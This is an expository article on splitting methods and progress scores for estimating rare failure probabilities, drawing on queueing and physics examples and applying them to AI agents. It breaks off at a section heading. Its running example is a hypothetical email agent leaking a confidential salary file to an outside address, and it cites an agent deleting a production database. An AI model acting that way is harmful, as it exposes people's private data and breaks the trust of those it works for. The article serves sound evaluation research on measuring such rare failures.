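# Progress scores for estimating rare AI agent failures by splitting

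## How splitting uses a progress score

Splitting is a family of simulation methods for estimating the probability of a rare event. The person making the estimate (the evaluator) picks out runs of a random process that seem to be heading towards the event, copies them partway through and continues each copy independently, instead of repeatedly running the process from the start and counting how often the event occurs. According to *Unbiased Simulation of Rare Events in Continuous Time* (Hodgson, Johansen and Pollock, 2021), the idea goes back to Kahn and Harris (1951), who studied particles passing through nuclear shielding and credited the mathematician John von Neumann. *Multilevel Splitting for Estimating Rare Event Probabilities* (Glasserman, Heidelberger and colleagues, 1999) quotes their rule, which was to split a particle in two whenever it passed into a more important region and to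 give each copy half the original weight.

Telecommunications engineers, chemists and climate modellers later adopted the method, and researchers now apply it to language models. It also suits AI agents, programs in which a language model carries out a task by taking actions such as running commands or sending messages. Every version needs a progress score to pick out the promising runs. The evaluator computes this number from an unfinished run to measure how close the run is to the event. Queueing theorists call the score an importance function, and physicists and chemists call it a reaction coordinate.

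### Why counting failures is not enough

Some agent failures matter even when they are extremely rare. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) give the example of an agent that deletes a production database, and note that with a billion people running agents, a one-in-a-billion failure could still happen many times. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) make a similar calculation for chatbots. ChatGPT reportedly receives more than 2.5 billion messages a day, so a behaviour with a probability of one in a million would occur thousands of times daily.

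Direct sampling estimates such a probability by running the agent N times and counting the failures. If the true probability is p, the relative variance of the estimate (its variance divided by p²) is about 1/(Np), so the relative error is about one over the square root of the expected number of failures. A relative error of 10% therefore requires about 100 failures, which at p = 10⁻⁵ means about ten million runs. *SCARCE* (2026), a paper on rare failures of AI systems, gives the same order of magnitude for this case. Most evaluators can't run an agent that many times, because each run takes many model calls.

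A smaller test usually ends with no failures, which is only weak evidence that failures are rare. A thousand runs without a failure rule out, at 95% confidence, only failure probabilities above about 0.3%. The same test results can also support very different claims about deployment. Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, consider an agent that fails all ten of its attempts at each of four stages of a dangerous task. Under their assumptions, the chance that the agent completes the task in deployment stays below 1% for up to 169 attempts if every failed attempt sends it back to the beginning, but for only 10 attempts if it keeps the stages it has passed.

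### The failure event, the score and the levels

Suppose an assistant agent handles a user's email, and the evaluator wants the probability that, on a routine instruction, it sends a confidential salary file to somebody outside the company. A trajectory is one complete run, with all the agent's actions and observations. A prefix is a trajectory up to some step, from which the run can continue. To continue this agent's run, the evaluator has to save the state of the mailbox along with the text. The failure event is the precisely defined outcome whose probability the evaluator wants. In this example, it is a sent message with the salary file attached and at least one outside address. A script can check whether the event occurred in a finished trajectory.

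Yang and colleagues note that a score used to guide a search must take informative values on partial trajectories, before any failure has happened. A yes-or-no check doesn't do this, so the evaluator writes a progress score by hand. It starts at 0 and rises to 1 when the agent opens the folder with the salary file, to 2 when it attaches the file to a draft, to 3 when that draft has an outside address, and to 4 when the agent sends it. The levels are the thresholds 1 to 4 on this score. If the agent later removes the attachment, the levels it has already reached still count.

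A trajectory that fails must have reached all four levels, so the failure probability breaks up into a product:

P(failure) = P(level 1) × P(level 2 | level 1) × P(level 3 | level 2) × P(level 4 | level 3)

Each factor after the first is the chance that a trajectory reaches a level, given that it has reached the previous one. If there are four factors and each is 0.1, their product is one in 10,000. A probability of 0.1 is easy to measure if the evaluator has plenty of prefixes to start from, and copying supplies them.

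The basic procedure is short. The evaluator starts N₀ trajectories. Whenever one of them first reaches a level below the last, the evaluator replaces it with R copies and runs each copy on, independently, until it reaches the next level or the task ends. With k levels, if M trajectories reach the last one, the estimate is

M / (N₀ × Rᵏ⁻¹)

The division by Rᵏ⁻¹ undoes the inflation that the copying caused.

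### Why the estimate is unbiased whatever the score

An estimate is unbiased if it is correct on average over infinitely many repetitions of the whole procedure. Tracking the trajectories' weights shows that splitting gives an unbiased estimate. A trajectory's weight is the share of probability it represents. Each starting trajectory gets a weight of 1/N₀, and when a trajectory is copied, its R copies share its weight equally. The estimate is the total weight of the trajectories that end in failure.

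The failure probability h(x) is the chance that prefix x, continued normally, ends in the failure event. We then sum weight × h(x) over all trajectories.

- At the start every prefix has h = P(failure) and the weights add up to 1, so the sum equals P(failure).
- When the agent takes a step, h may go up or down, but its average after the step equals its value before. On average the sum stays put.
- When the evaluator copies a prefix of weight w, the R copies contribute R × (w/R) × h(x) = w × h(x), exactly what the parent contributed.
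- At the end h is 1 for each failure and 0 for everything else, so the sum has become the total weight of the failures.

The average of the estimate is therefore P(failure). The progress score is used only to decide when to copy, and copying doesn't change the sum, so even a poor score cannot shift the average. This holds as long as the decision to copy depends only on what has happened so far and every copy continues under the agent's ordinary behaviour. Liu and colleagues prove the same property for weighted ensemble, a related method in which the evaluator sorts prefixes into bins and resamples them within each bin while preserving the bin's total weight. The property holds for any choice of bins.

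Weights also account for failures that bypass the score. Suppose the agent forwards an old message that already has the salary file in it. It never opens the folder, so its score stays at 0 until the moment of sending, and the evaluator never copies the run. The estimate stays unbiased as long as the evaluator counts this failure at its undivided weight. With R = 10, that is a thousand times the weight of a failure that came up through the levels, because each of three rounds of copying divided that failure's weight by 10. However, an estimator that relies on rare, heavily weighted failures can come out too low in nearly every repetition and still be right on average. A later section discusses this apparent bias.

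### What copying buys: an example with numbers

Take four levels, each passed with probability 0.1, and R = 10. Glasserman and colleagues analyse this simplest setting by grouping the runs into trees. A tree consists of R runs from the start together with all their descendants. With R = 1/p, where p is now the chance of passing one level, each stage of a tree produces on average one survivor, who has R copies in the next stage, of which on average one survives again. Such a population is a branching process. Its expected size stays at 1, and every level adds 1 − p to its variance, so after k levels the relative variance of one tree's estimate is

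k(1 − p) = 4 × 0.9 = 3.6

One tree gives a very noisy estimate, but it takes only about kR = 40 segments, where a segment runs from one level to the next or to the end of the task. A thousand trees take about 40,000 segments and reduce the relative variance to 0.0036, a relative error of about 6%. About a thousand trajectories will have reached the failure event, but many share ancestors, so they provide less information than a thousand independent failures would.

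With 40,000 complete direct runs, the evaluator would expect 4 failures and a relative error of about 50%. Reducing that error to 6% would take about 2.8 million direct runs. The gap between splitting and direct sampling widens quickly as the event gets rarer. With eight such levels, the failure probability is 10⁻⁸, and splitting reaches the same precision with 2,000 trees of 80 segments each, or 160,000 segments, while direct sampling would need about 28 billion runs.

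R has to suit the difficulty of the levels. With too few copies, the trees die out before they reach the top, and with too many, the number of segments grows very large. By the same branching-process formulas, setting R to 5 or 20 instead of 10 in the eight-level example takes about eight times as much computation for the same precision. An evaluator seldom knows the passing probabilities beforehand, and Hodgson and colleagues describe a variant that avoids this problem by keeping the population at a fixed size N. It refills the population at each level by drawing at random from the survivors, and multiplies the surviving fractions together.

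### The ideal score

All these figures rest on the assumption that every prefix entering a level has the same chance of reaching the next one. Glasserman and colleagues state this as a condition of their simplest model, and it holds, for instance, when a memoryless process can enter each level in only one way. An agent can enter a level in many ways. In the email example, one prefix reaches level 2 because the agent attached the salary file to a note for the head of payroll, and another because it attached the file to a reply in a thread that includes an outside auditor. The second is far more likely to end in a leak, but both score 2, so the evaluator makes ten copies of each. If most of the failure probability comes from a few prefixes like the second, the estimate depends on how many of those the evaluator happened to sample, and making ten copies of the others does not make it more reliable.

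The assumption also points to the best possible score. If every prefix entering a level has the same chance of passing the next level, and the same holds all the way up, then all prefixes entering that level have the same failure probability h from there, equal to the product of the remaining factors. For this to be true wherever the evaluator puts the levels, prefixes with equal scores must have equal h, and h must increase with the score. The simplest such score is h itself, which is also called the value function, the committor (in chemistry and physics) and the optimal twist (in work on steering language models).

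Any strictly increasing function of h works as well as h itself. The condition h ≥ 0.01 selects the same prefixes as log₁₀ h ≥ −2 or h² ≥ 0.0001, so if the levels are converted to match, the evaluator copies the same prefixes at the same moments. A useful score therefore has to put prefixes in the right order, but its values need not be probabilities or close to them.

*On the Asymptotic Normality of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting* (Cérou, Delyon and colleagues, 2018) gives bounds on how much the score's ordering of states matters, for continuous random processes and large populations. The variance has an unavoidable part and an extra part that grows with the spread of h among states at the same level. With h as the score, that spread is zero. For a failure probability of one in 10,000 and a population of N trajectories, the relative variance is then about 9.2/N. With the worst possible score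 it can approach 20,000/N, twice the relative variance of N direct runs. For weighted ensemble on language models, Liu and colleagues find a corresponding term, the spread of h among prefixes in the same bin.

Unlike a continuous process, an agent can jump past several levels in a single action, for example by raising h from 0.001 to 0.5. Even with the ideal score, prefixes entering a level will therefore differ somewhat in h. When a run has a deadline, the ideal score depends on the time left as well as the current state, as *Computing return times or return periods with rare event algorithms* (2017) points out. An email agent that opens the salary file at step 10 of 200 has more opportunity to leak it than one that opens it at step 195.

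Nobody has h in practice, because its value before the first step is the probability the evaluator set out to estimate. Yang and colleagues explain that calculating h exactly for a language model would require a sum over every possible continuation. For GPT-2 Small, a small model from 2019 with a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ sequences of just ten tokens. Climate modellers face the same circular problem. In *Constructing efficient score functions for rare event simulation in high-dimensional ocean-climate models*, Esclapez, Jacques-Dumas and colleagues (2026) estimate the chance that a major Atlantic current system collapses in a simplified ocean model. They start with a rough score and improve it using the trajectories that splitting produces. Learning h from samples is hard for language models too, because ordinary runs contain so few failures. The section on twisted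 sequential Monte Carlo covers this difficulty.

### Letting the scores set the levels

The worked example assumed a probability of 0.1 at each level for convenience, but in practice the evaluator has to choose where to place the levels. Adaptive splitting places them during the run. The evaluator sets the next level at a chosen quantile of the current scores, such as the value that only the top tenth exceed, then drops the trajectories below it and replaces them with copies of the rest. With that quantile, each factor in the product is close to 0.1 by construction. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) use adaptive levels on small language models to estimate probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, although they copy points in the space of a model's internal activations rather than trajectories.

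Cérou and colleagues study a version that replaces one trajectory at a time. The evaluator runs N trajectories to the end and discards the one whose highest score is the lowest. The evaluator then picks another trajectory at random, copies it up to the moment it first reached the discarded trajectory's highest score, and runs a fresh continuation from there. Each replacement multiplies the estimate by 1 − 1/N, so with N = 100 and a failure probability of one in 10,000, the procedure takes roughly 920 replacements. The estimate is still unbiased, even though the levels depend on the data. Cérou and Guyader (2014) show in *Fluctuation Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting* that adaptive levels are asymptotically as precise as fixed levels in the best positions.

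Adaptive levels work most smoothly when the score takes many values. With the email score, about 90 of the first 100 trajectories would tie at 0, and the evaluator would have to drop them all at once and rebuild the population from the remaining ten. Adaptive levels also don't fix a bad ranking, because they only move the thresholds along whatever score the evaluator has chosen. The reply to the auditor's thread still gets a 2, the same as the note to payroll.

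## Queue overflow, where the obvious score can fail

Queueing theory has a well-studied example of a score that ranks prefixes badly. The system's state is just two numbers, and researchers can calculate the true probability of the rare event, so they can see how far off an estimate is.

In a tandem Jackson network, customers arrive at random at an average rate λ, wait for the first of two servers, then wait for the second, and leave. The servers work at average rates μ₁ and μ₂, both higher than λ. Service times are exponentially distributed, so the chance of any future event depends only on the current queue lengths, x₁ and x₂. The system starts empty, and the rare event is that the second queue reaches length n before the system empties again.

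The obvious progress score is x₂, which starts at 0 and reaches n exactly when the event occurs. Glasserman and colleagues tried this score, placing a level at every second customer and making four copies at each level. They kept the second server busy half the time and tested two speeds for the first server.

| First server busy | n | True probability | Estimate | Reported relative error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
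| 25% of the time | 20 | 1.27 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.25 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.4% |
| 25% of the time | 60 | 1.16 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 1.10 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 9% |
| 25% of the time | 100 | 1.05 × 10⁻³⁰ | 9.73 × 10⁻³¹ | 20% |
| 75% of the time | 20 | 3.82 × 10⁻⁶ | 3.85 × 10⁻⁶ | 3.9% |
| 75% of the time | 60 | 3.47 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 9.61 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 73% |
| 75% of the time | 100 | 3.16 × 10⁻³⁰ | 7.85 × 10⁻³² | 188% |

When the first server is fast, splitting works well even at a probability of 10⁻³⁰. When it is slow, the estimate at n = 100 is 40 times too low, and still 14 times too low after adding the full reported error. Yet the same score gives an excellent estimate at n = 20. This is worrying because an evaluator could check the score against direct sampling only at a length like 20, where the event is common enough to count, and would find nothing wrong.

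### What happens before the second queue grows

The trouble comes from how the overflow usually happens. *State-dependent importance sampling for a Jackson tandem network* (Miretskiy, Scheinhardt and Mandjes, 2008) derives the most likely path to overflow using large deviations theory, the branch of probability that studies how exponentially unlikely events happen. Its formulas apply directly to the slow-first-server case in the table, which corresponds to λ = 1, μ₁ = 4/3 and μ₂ = 2. For n = 100, the path has two stages.

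1. Arrivals speed up from 1 to 4/3 per unit of time, and the first server slows down from 4/3 to 1. The first queue grows by one customer every three units of time until it holds a fraction (μ₂ − μ₁)/(μ₂ − λ) of n, which here is two thirds. This takes about 200 units of time and builds a backlog of about 67 customers. The second server easily keeps up, so the second queue stays close to empty.
2. The first server now speeds up to 2 and the second slows down to 1. The backlog drains into the second queue, which gains one customer per unit of time and reaches 100 just as the first queue runs out.

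The backlog matters because it lets the first server send customers to the second queue faster than new customers arrive. Without a backlog, the first server has to wait for new arrivals.

During the first stage x₂ hardly moves, so the evaluator makes almost no copies, even though the run is becoming much more likely to overflow. By the formulas of Miretskiy and colleagues, a run with a backlog of 67 is about (μ₁/λ)⁶⁷, or 2 × 10⁸, times as likely to fail as a run at the start. It has covered about eight of the thirty orders of magnitude between the start and the overflow, but its score is still near zero. Such a run is also very unlikely to occur without copying, since only about one in 200 million builds a backlog that long.

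The evaluator instead copies runs in which the second queue happened to grow while the first stayed short. According to Glasserman and colleagues, most runs that reach the halfway level have a first queue near zero, whereas the runs that go on to overflow typically have a first queue proportional to n, about 33 customers in this example. The evaluator therefore starts most of the copies from states that seldom lead to overflow. The estimator is still unbiased, but its average depends on rare repetitions in which a run reaches the halfway level with a long first queue.

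When the second server is slower, the most likely path has only one stage. The second queue grows steadily while the first stays short, so x₂ measures nearly all of the progress.

### Levels that fit the likeliest path

Glasserman, Heidelberger and colleagues (1998), in *A large deviations perspective on the efficiency of multilevel splitting*, turned this observation into a necessary condition. Levels define a sequence of sets of states, each inside the one before, with the rare event innermost. Splitting is efficient only if these sets are consistent with the most likely path to the rare event. In the two-queue example they aren't, because the most likely way to get 50 customers into the second queue differs from the way the system passes 50 on the way to 100. Wadman, Crommelin and Frank (2014), in *A Separated Splitting Technique for Disconnected Rare Event Sets*, call this mismatch path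 deviation.

Efficiency here means asymptotic optimality, which roughly requires that the work needed for a fixed relative error grow more slowly than exponentially in n. The 1998 paper shows that the fit matters whether the number of levels is fixed or grows with n. For a growing number, it gives necessary conditions in terms of large deviations rates. These conditions indicate that splitting will often fail to be asymptotically optimal even with appropriately chosen levels.

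In one of its examples, the rare event is instead that both queues exceed n at the same moment, and the score is the length of the shorter queue. The arrival rate is 1 and the servers work at rates 3 and 2, in either order. *Splitting for Rare Event Simulation* (Dean and Dupuis, 2007) revisits the example and reports that this score performs very poorly. It does so even though it seems to suit the event, since both queues have to grow, and its levels look consistent with the most likely path.

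The score can fail because of states away from the most likely path. The probability of the event shrinks by a factor of about six for each unit of n, so the evaluator makes about six copies for each customer added to the shorter queue. A run with a long first queue and an empty second one has a score of 0, so the evaluator hasn't copied it and it carries its full weight. Only the second queue still has to grow, and by the same large deviations theory, the probability of success falls by a factor of about two for each extra customer needed. Six copies per customer are therefore far too many, and the run produces many heavily weighted successes. Such runs are rare, so the estimate varies widely depending on whether one appears.

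### Estimating the ideal score by running time backwards

One repair is to approximate the ideal score, the failure probability from here, h(x). Garvels, van Ommeren and Kroese (2002), in *On the importance function in splitting simulation*, put it on a convenient scale:

score(x) = ½ ln( h(x) / h(start) )

On this scale, each whole number is a level, and the chance of passing from one level to the next is always e⁻², or about 0.135, a value that earlier work on splitting had recommended.

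The evaluator estimates h by simulating the queues backwards. A queueing system in long-run equilibrium is also a random process with known rules when run in reverse. The evaluator starts this reversed process in states where the second queue is full and records which states it passes through. Each backward path from an overflow to a state x is also a forward path from x to an overflow. The probabilities of the two paths differ only by the ratio of the long-run frequencies of their end states, which are known from theory for these networks. Averaging the backward paths, corrected by this ratio, gives an estimate of h(x). Every run begins with an overflow, so the evaluator never has to wait for one.

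The evaluator has to guess how many customers are in the first queue when the second fills up. Garvels and colleagues use the long-run frequencies for this too, which biases the estimate of h by an unknown amount. For this reason, they warn against estimating the overflow probability directly from the backward runs. The estimate of h is still safe to use as a score, because splitting is unbiased with any score.

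They tested the method on a variant of the two-queue system in which the first queue has limited room. They compared scores by multiplying computing time by the squared relative error. Halving this figure halves the time needed for a given precision. With their slowest first server and n = 100, the figure was 35,000 with x₂ as the score, 500 with the score from backward runs and 51 with the exact ideal score, which they could compute because the system is small. They report that the ideal score typically improves the figure by a factor of 2 to 200, although several cases in their tables show more.

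The same tables also show a failure that the reported error did not reveal. With the first server twice as fast and n = 100, the x₂ score gave an estimate 13% lower than the ideal score did. The reported relative errors were only 4% for the x₂ score and 2% for the ideal score, so the gap is hard to attribute to chance.

With three queues in a row, calculating the ideal score was infeasible, and the backward estimates became so noisy that the score jumped erratically from one state to the next. Garvels and colleagues had to smooth it. The smoothed score still reduced the simulation effort by a factor of about 8 for an overflow at length 10 and about 370 at length 20.

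### Scores built from subsolutions

Dean and Dupuis show that a score can do well without being close to h everywhere. Measure queue lengths as fractions of n, and let W(x) be the exponential rate for state x, so that the chance of reaching the rare event from there is roughly e^(−nW(x)). W is thus a kind of remaining distance. They replace it with a simpler function W̄, which must be zero or less wherever the event has occurred and must satisfy, for every pair of states x and y,

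W̄(x) − W̄(y) ≤ J(x, y)

Here J(x, y) is defined so that the system goes from x to y with probability roughly e^(−nJ(x, y)). A function that meets both requirements is called a subsolution, after the differential equation that W solves.

The evaluator uses the fall in W̄ since the start as the progress score, and sets the copying so that a fall of d multiplies the number of trajectories by e^(nd). Between x and y, copying multiplies the number by e^(n(W̄(x) − W̄(y))), while a fraction e^(−nJ(x, y)) of the trajectories at x reach y. The condition W̄(x) − W̄(y) ≤ J(x, y) ensures that copying never more than replaces the trajectories lost along the way. The shorter-queue score has levels that suit the most likely path, but the condition must hold between all pairs of states, and it fails from a state with a long first queue and an empty second queue to one where both queues are long.

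Stated loosely, the first of two theorems is that the number of trajectories grows slower than exponentially if and only if W̄ is a subsolution. The second is that, for a subsolution, the average of the squared estimate shrinks at the rate W + W̄, with both functions evaluated at the starting state. Direct sampling corresponds to W̄ = 0, and splitting is asymptotically optimal when W̄ = W at the starting state. A cautious subsolution, with a starting value between 0 and W, gives part of the gain over direct sampling, and the evaluator can calculate how much.

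For two queues in series a good subsolution turns out to be very simple. The score is

x₁ ln(μ₁/λ) + x₂ ln(μ₂/λ)

In the long run, the fraction of time the network spends with queue lengths x₁ and x₂ is proportional to (λ/μ₁)^x₁ × (λ/μ₂)^x₂. The score is minus the logarithm of that product, so two states with the same score are equally rare.

For the slow-first-server case at the start of this section, the formula gives 0.29x₁ + 0.69x₂. A customer in the first queue counts for about 0.4 of a customer in the second, so the backlog of 67 counts for about 28. The run that had a score near zero is now 28% of the way to the top, which is consistent with its having covered eight of the thirty orders of magnitude. The score matches the remaining exponential rate that Miretskiy and colleagues found at every point along the most likely path.

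Dean and Dupuis tested the formula on the event that both queues exceed n, using 20,000 starting runs per estimate. At n = 30, with the faster server first, the true probability is 2.64 × 10⁻²³ and their estimate was 2.66 × 10⁻²³, with a standard error of about 2%. The computation took 639 seconds, partly because some runs produced over 3,000 simultaneous copies. Shrinking the score by 5% cut the time to 98 seconds but raised the standard error to 5%. Overall efficiency was about the same, and the number of simultaneous copies was much more tightly controlled.

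They also tried a network that switches at random between two modes with different service rates. The score used only the queue lengths and ignored the mode, and at n = 30 the estimate was 1.36 × 10⁻²⁹ against a true value of 1.39 × 10⁻²⁹. Evidently a score can leave out part of the state and still give an accurate estimate. The mode keeps switching during a long overflow, so its value at any one moment has little effect on the outcome, whereas a backlog of 67 customers persists and affects the outcome far more.

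### The cost in larger networks

A guarantee that the work grows slower than exponentially is weak, since the work could still grow faster than any power of n. *Analysis of a Splitting Estimator for Rare Event Probabilities in Jackson Networks* (Blanchet, Leder and Shi, 2011) proves a stronger guarantee for networks with any number of stations. The rare event is that the total number of customers in a chosen group of stations reaches n before the network empties. With levels placed as Dean and Dupuis recommend, the work needed for a fixed relative error grows at most like n^(2β+1), where β is the number of bottleneck stations in the group. With a single bottleneck, doubling n multiplies this bound by eight.

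Blanchet and colleagues argue that direct sampling is too easy a benchmark, because the computation it needs grows exponentially. Solving a system of linear equations gives the exact probability, with work that grows like n^(3d−2). By these bounds, splitting needs much less work than the equations in large networks with few bottlenecks. It needs more when there are two stations and both are bottlenecks, since the bound is n⁵ for splitting and n⁴ for the equations. Blanchet and colleagues also mention a newer algorithm for Jackson networks that is faster than either, but it relies on special properties of these networks, whereas splitting can in principle work on almost any random process.

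All of these repairs rely on knowing how the overflow comes about. Garvels and colleagues attribute the natural score's failure to its using no information about the system's behaviour, and Glasserman and colleagues likewise conclude that splitting in several dimensions requires an understanding of how the rare event occurs. A score has to give credit for preparation as well as for visible closeness to the event. Like x₂, the email score from the previous section gives no credit for preparation. An agent that adds an outside auditor to a thread before touching the salary file still scores 0, although a leak has become more likely. In the queue example, a customer waiting in the first line should, according to theory, count 0.4 times as much as one in the second. No such formula exists for the auditor's address, so the evaluator has to judge how much it should add to the score.

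## Two routes to the same event, and estimates that come out low

The overflow in the two-queue example usually happened in one way, and the obvious score did not count the first stage as progress. Other rare events can happen in several different ways. A score may then measure progress well along one route but barely measure it along another, in which case most estimates will leave out the second route's share of the probability. Physicists and mathematicians have studied this problem with a simulated particle that can cross from one well to another by two routes.

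### A particle with two ways across

The particle moves over a landscape whose height at the point (x, y) is V(x, y). In each time step of length h, it slides a little downhill and receives a random kick:

new position = old position − h × (slope of V) + √(2h/β) × (Gaussian noise)

Here β is the inverse of the temperature. A larger β means weaker kicks, so the particle climbs out of a well less often.

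Rolland and Simonnet (2014), in *Statistical behavior of adaptive multilevel splitting algorithms in simple models*, used a particle moving in a landscape with deep wells at (−1, 0) and (1, 0). The particle starts beside the left well, and the rare event is that it reaches the right well before falling back into the left one. It can take either of two routes around a hump between the wells.

- The lower route crosses a single pass near (0, −0.3), which is 2.6 units higher than the wells.
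- The upper route crosses a slightly lower pass near (−0.6, 1.1), at a height of 2.32. It then drops into a shallow third well near (0, 1.5), from which the particle has to climb another 0.52.

They ran adaptive splitting with three progress scores. The linear score is (x + 1)/2, which measures only how far right the particle has moved. The norm score is ½√((x + 1)² + ½y²), a kind of distance from the left well, so it also counts movement in the y direction. The committor is the true probability of success from each point. They could calculate it on a grid because the landscape has only two dimensions.

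The linear score suits the lower route, where the particle moves steadily to the right as it climbs. On the upper route, the particle first moves mainly in the y direction. At the top of the first pass it has done the hardest part and has very roughly one chance in four of completing the crossing, but its linear score is only 0.2. A particle at x = −0.6 on the lower route also scores 0.2, although it has climbed only about 1.1 of the 2.6 units. At β = 10, particles at this lower point are on the order of 100,000 times as common as those on the upper pass, so they receive nearly all the copies. The norm score gives about 0.44 to the particle on the upper pass and 0.2 to the one on the lower route.

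### What happens as the crossing gets rarer

At high temperatures, most crossings take the lower route because it is shorter. At low temperatures, most take the upper route because its highest pass is lower. The change happens gradually around β = 5.

With 20,000 trajectories, runs using the linear score found both routes at high temperatures and near the changeover. At β = 10 they usually found only the lower route, which by then was less likely than the upper one. Runs using the norm or committor score found the upper route, and those using the committor also kept some crossings by the lower route.

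Rolland and Simonnet divided the variance by its theoretical value for an ideal score. With the committor, the ratio stayed close to 1 at every temperature. With the norm score, it rose slowly as the crossing became rarer. With the linear score, it rose far above 1 around the changeover and then returned to 1 at larger β. That return is misleading, because at low temperatures nearly every repetition produces only crossings by the lower route. The estimates then vary about as little as they would under an ideal score, but they leave out the more likely route.

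The size of the error fits this explanation. The chance of crossing a pass of height H falls roughly like e^(−βH), so an estimate based on the lower route falls like e^(−2.6β), while the true probability falls like e^(−2.32β). The gap between their logarithms should grow by 0.28 for each unit of β. Rolland and Simonnet found that it grew by about 0.25 per unit beyond β = 5. At the coldest temperatures they tested, the estimates were too low by more than a factor of ten.

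They measured this error using the average number of replacements the algorithm made, which corresponds to the average logarithm of the estimate. A few very large estimates hardly affect an average of logarithms, so this figure describes a typical repetition, and the average estimate over all repetitions could still be correct. Indeed, with the linear score, the number of replacements was skewed towards low values, which correspond to large estimates.

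Even the better scores needed a large enough population. With 100 trajectories at β = 5, the fluctuation in the number of replacements was 10.7 for the norm score, 3.9 for the linear score and 1.6 for the committor, on a scale where theory predicts 1. The norm score's skew shrank quickly once the population reached about 250.

The linear score also gave wrong crossing times. A particle on the upper route gets stuck in the third well, and its average stay there grows exponentially with β. With the linear score, the estimated crossing time followed this growth up to a certain β, then levelled off and fell to the much shorter time of the lower route. A larger population only moved the fall to a larger β.

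Rolland and Simonnet reproduced this behaviour in a model with just three states: the start, the third well and the target. They represented a limited population as a cap on the longest crossing the simulation can find. In this model, the estimated time turns away from its true exponential growth at about

β = 2 ln(cap) + ln 2

Each extra unit of β therefore requires a cap about 1.65 times as long. They conclude that with the linear score, the population would have to grow exponentially with β to keep the crossing times accurate.

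### An unbiased estimate that is nearly always too low

Bréhier, Gazeau and colleagues (2018), in *Unbiasedness of some generalized Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms*, proved that adaptive splitting is unbiased for any score, any population size and any number of trajectories replaced in each round. Earlier proofs had assumed the ideal score and an idealised way of drawing new trajectories. The new proof covers processes that move in discrete steps, as an agent does, and extends the weight argument from the first section to levels that depend on the data. The proof requires the evaluator to handle ties between trajectories correctly.

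They tested the theorem on almost the same landscape, with 100 trajectories per repetition and up to six million repetitions per score. The table compares two of their scores at β = 10, the distance from the left well and x alone.

| | Distance from the left well | x alone |
|---|---|---|
| Repetitions with an estimate above zero | 62% | 92% |
| Share of these that found only the upper route | 51% | 0.04% |
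| Their average estimate | 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Share of these that found only the lower route | 48% | 99% |
| Their average estimate | 5.2 × 10⁻¹¹ | 1.8 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| Average over all six million repetitions | 6.2 × 10⁻¹¹ | 6.8 × 10⁻¹¹ |

The two scores give similar overall averages, as the theorem implies, but the individual estimates behind those averages are very different. With x as the score, nearly every repetition found only the lower route, and the estimates from these repetitions averaged less than a third of the true probability. Most of the rest of the overall average came from about one repetition in 2,700, in which every successful trajectory took the upper route and the estimates averaged more than 2,000 times the true probability. An evaluator who ran 100 repetitions would have a 96% chance of seeing none of these very high estimates.

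The estimates in these unusual repetitions are so large because one trajectory gets over the upper pass early, when the evaluator has dropped few trajectories and each one still carries a large weight. That trajectory is then much more likely than the others to reach each new level, and its copies soon take over the population. Such takeovers are common in small populations. In one repetition with 20 trajectories, Bréhier and colleagues found that all 20 final trajectories descended from two ancestors.

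Bréhier and colleagues call the resulting error apparent bias and trace the idea to work by Glasserman and colleagues on splitting. An estimator has apparent bias if it is correct on average but so skewed that nearly every repetition gives too low a value. *Fluctuations of Rare Event Simulation with Monte Carlo Splitting* (2022) calls this a well-known feature of rare-event estimates and says that an analysis based on variance alone misses the typical underestimate. The very low queue estimates in the previous section are another example.

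The table also shows that the share of repetitions that find the event is a poor guide to a score's quality. The distance score returned zero in 38% of repetitions, compared with 8% for x, because many of its trajectories got trapped in the third well just below the top level. Yet its estimate of the upper route's probability had a confidence interval about 39 times narrower. Using x would require roughly 1,500 times as many repetitions to match that precision.

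Two routes do not cause trouble if the score treats them alike. Bréhier and colleagues showed this with a second landscape that they could adjust to have either one path or two mirror-image paths between the wells. With one path, the estimates fluctuated about equally for all four scores they tried. When there were two, the estimates fluctuated much more with x than with the other three scores, which treat both paths the same. The event was about equally probable in the two cases they compared, so rarity alone could not explain the difference.

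Some skew remains even with the ideal score. For a population of N that loses one trajectory at a time, the ratio of the estimate to the true probability p is approximately log-normal, with a median of

e^(−|ln p| / 2N)

For p = 10⁻¹⁰, the median estimate is 89% of the true value with N = 100, but 32% with N = 10. A small population alone can therefore make estimates look biased.

### A hidden route in the email example

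The same thing can happen with an agent. Suppose the email agent can leak the salary file in two ways. The visible route goes through all four levels of the score from the first section and has a probability of 10⁻⁶. The hidden route, the forwarded old message from the first section, has a probability of 10⁻⁵. The agent forwards this message only in its first action, so copying trajectories at level 1 or above can't produce more examples of the hidden route.

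The evaluator starts 1,000 trajectories, each with a weight of 1/1,000. The chance that at least one of them takes the hidden route is

1 − (1 − 10⁻⁵)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.01

In the other 99% of repetitions, the evaluator sees only the visible route and reports a value near 10⁻⁶. In the 1%, one trajectory leaks the file by the hidden route and counts at its full weight, so the evaluator reports about 10⁻³. The average over many repetitions is

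0.99 × 10⁻⁶ + 0.01 × 1.001 × 10⁻³ ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁵

This is the correct total. The estimator is unbiased, although no single repetition gives an answer close to the truth.

Twenty repetitions would probably all miss the hidden route, since the chance of that is (1 − 10⁻⁵)²⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.82. Their estimates would then be similar, and the average would be about eleven times too low. If each level has the same passing probability and the evaluator makes 32 copies at each, the branching formula from the first section gives a relative error of about 35% for one repetition and 8% for the average of twenty. The evaluator would report 10⁻⁶, give or take 8%, when the true probability is 1.1 × 10⁻⁵.

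If exactly one of the twenty repetitions finds the hidden route, the average becomes 5.1 × 10⁻⁵, which is almost five times too high. That repetition's estimate is a thousand times larger than each of the others, so the evaluator might discard it as an outlier. Doing so would bring the average back to 10⁻⁶ and remove the only evidence of the more common failure.

Splitting does not reduce the number of starting trajectories needed to measure failures by the hidden route. The evaluator finds one such failure for every 100,000 starting trajectories, the same rate as in direct sampling, so a relative error of 10% again requires about ten million starting trajectories.

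### Errors that remain however long the evaluator samples

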